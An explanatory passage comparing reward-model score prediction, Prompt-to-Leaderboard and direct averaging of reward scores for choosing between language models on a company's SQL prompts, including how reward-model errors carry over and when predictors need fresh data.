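Expected reward prediction repeats the reward model's errors and adds its own. If the reward model scores language model A's friendly explanations too highly, the predictor will also predict high scores for A. The predictor can't correct the reward model, so agreement between the two isn't evidence that either is accurate.

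Prompt-to-Leaderboard is more independent of the reward model, because training A against a reward model can't raise A's predicted score unless voters also like the result. But Arena's visitors rarely run a query before voting, so they may miss the same dropped customers as the reward model's annotators. If the average reward and Prompt-to-Leaderboard rank A and B differently on the same SQL prompts, the company should have analysts judge the answers to those prompts first.

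Both predictors need new data when a language model changes. Arena's users voted on responses that A gave with Arena's system prompt and settings. If the company adds its own instructions or fine-tunes A on its own queries, Prompt-to-Leaderboard still predicts votes for the old A. The company would then have to generate and score new responses, either to its SQL prompts or to the predictor's training prompts.

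The direct average is the better choice for comparing two candidates on one task, because a few hundred responses from each cost little to generate and reflect anything specific to the company's setup. Prompt-to-Leaderboard is most useful earlier, for narrowing a list of 130 language models to a handful worth testing.
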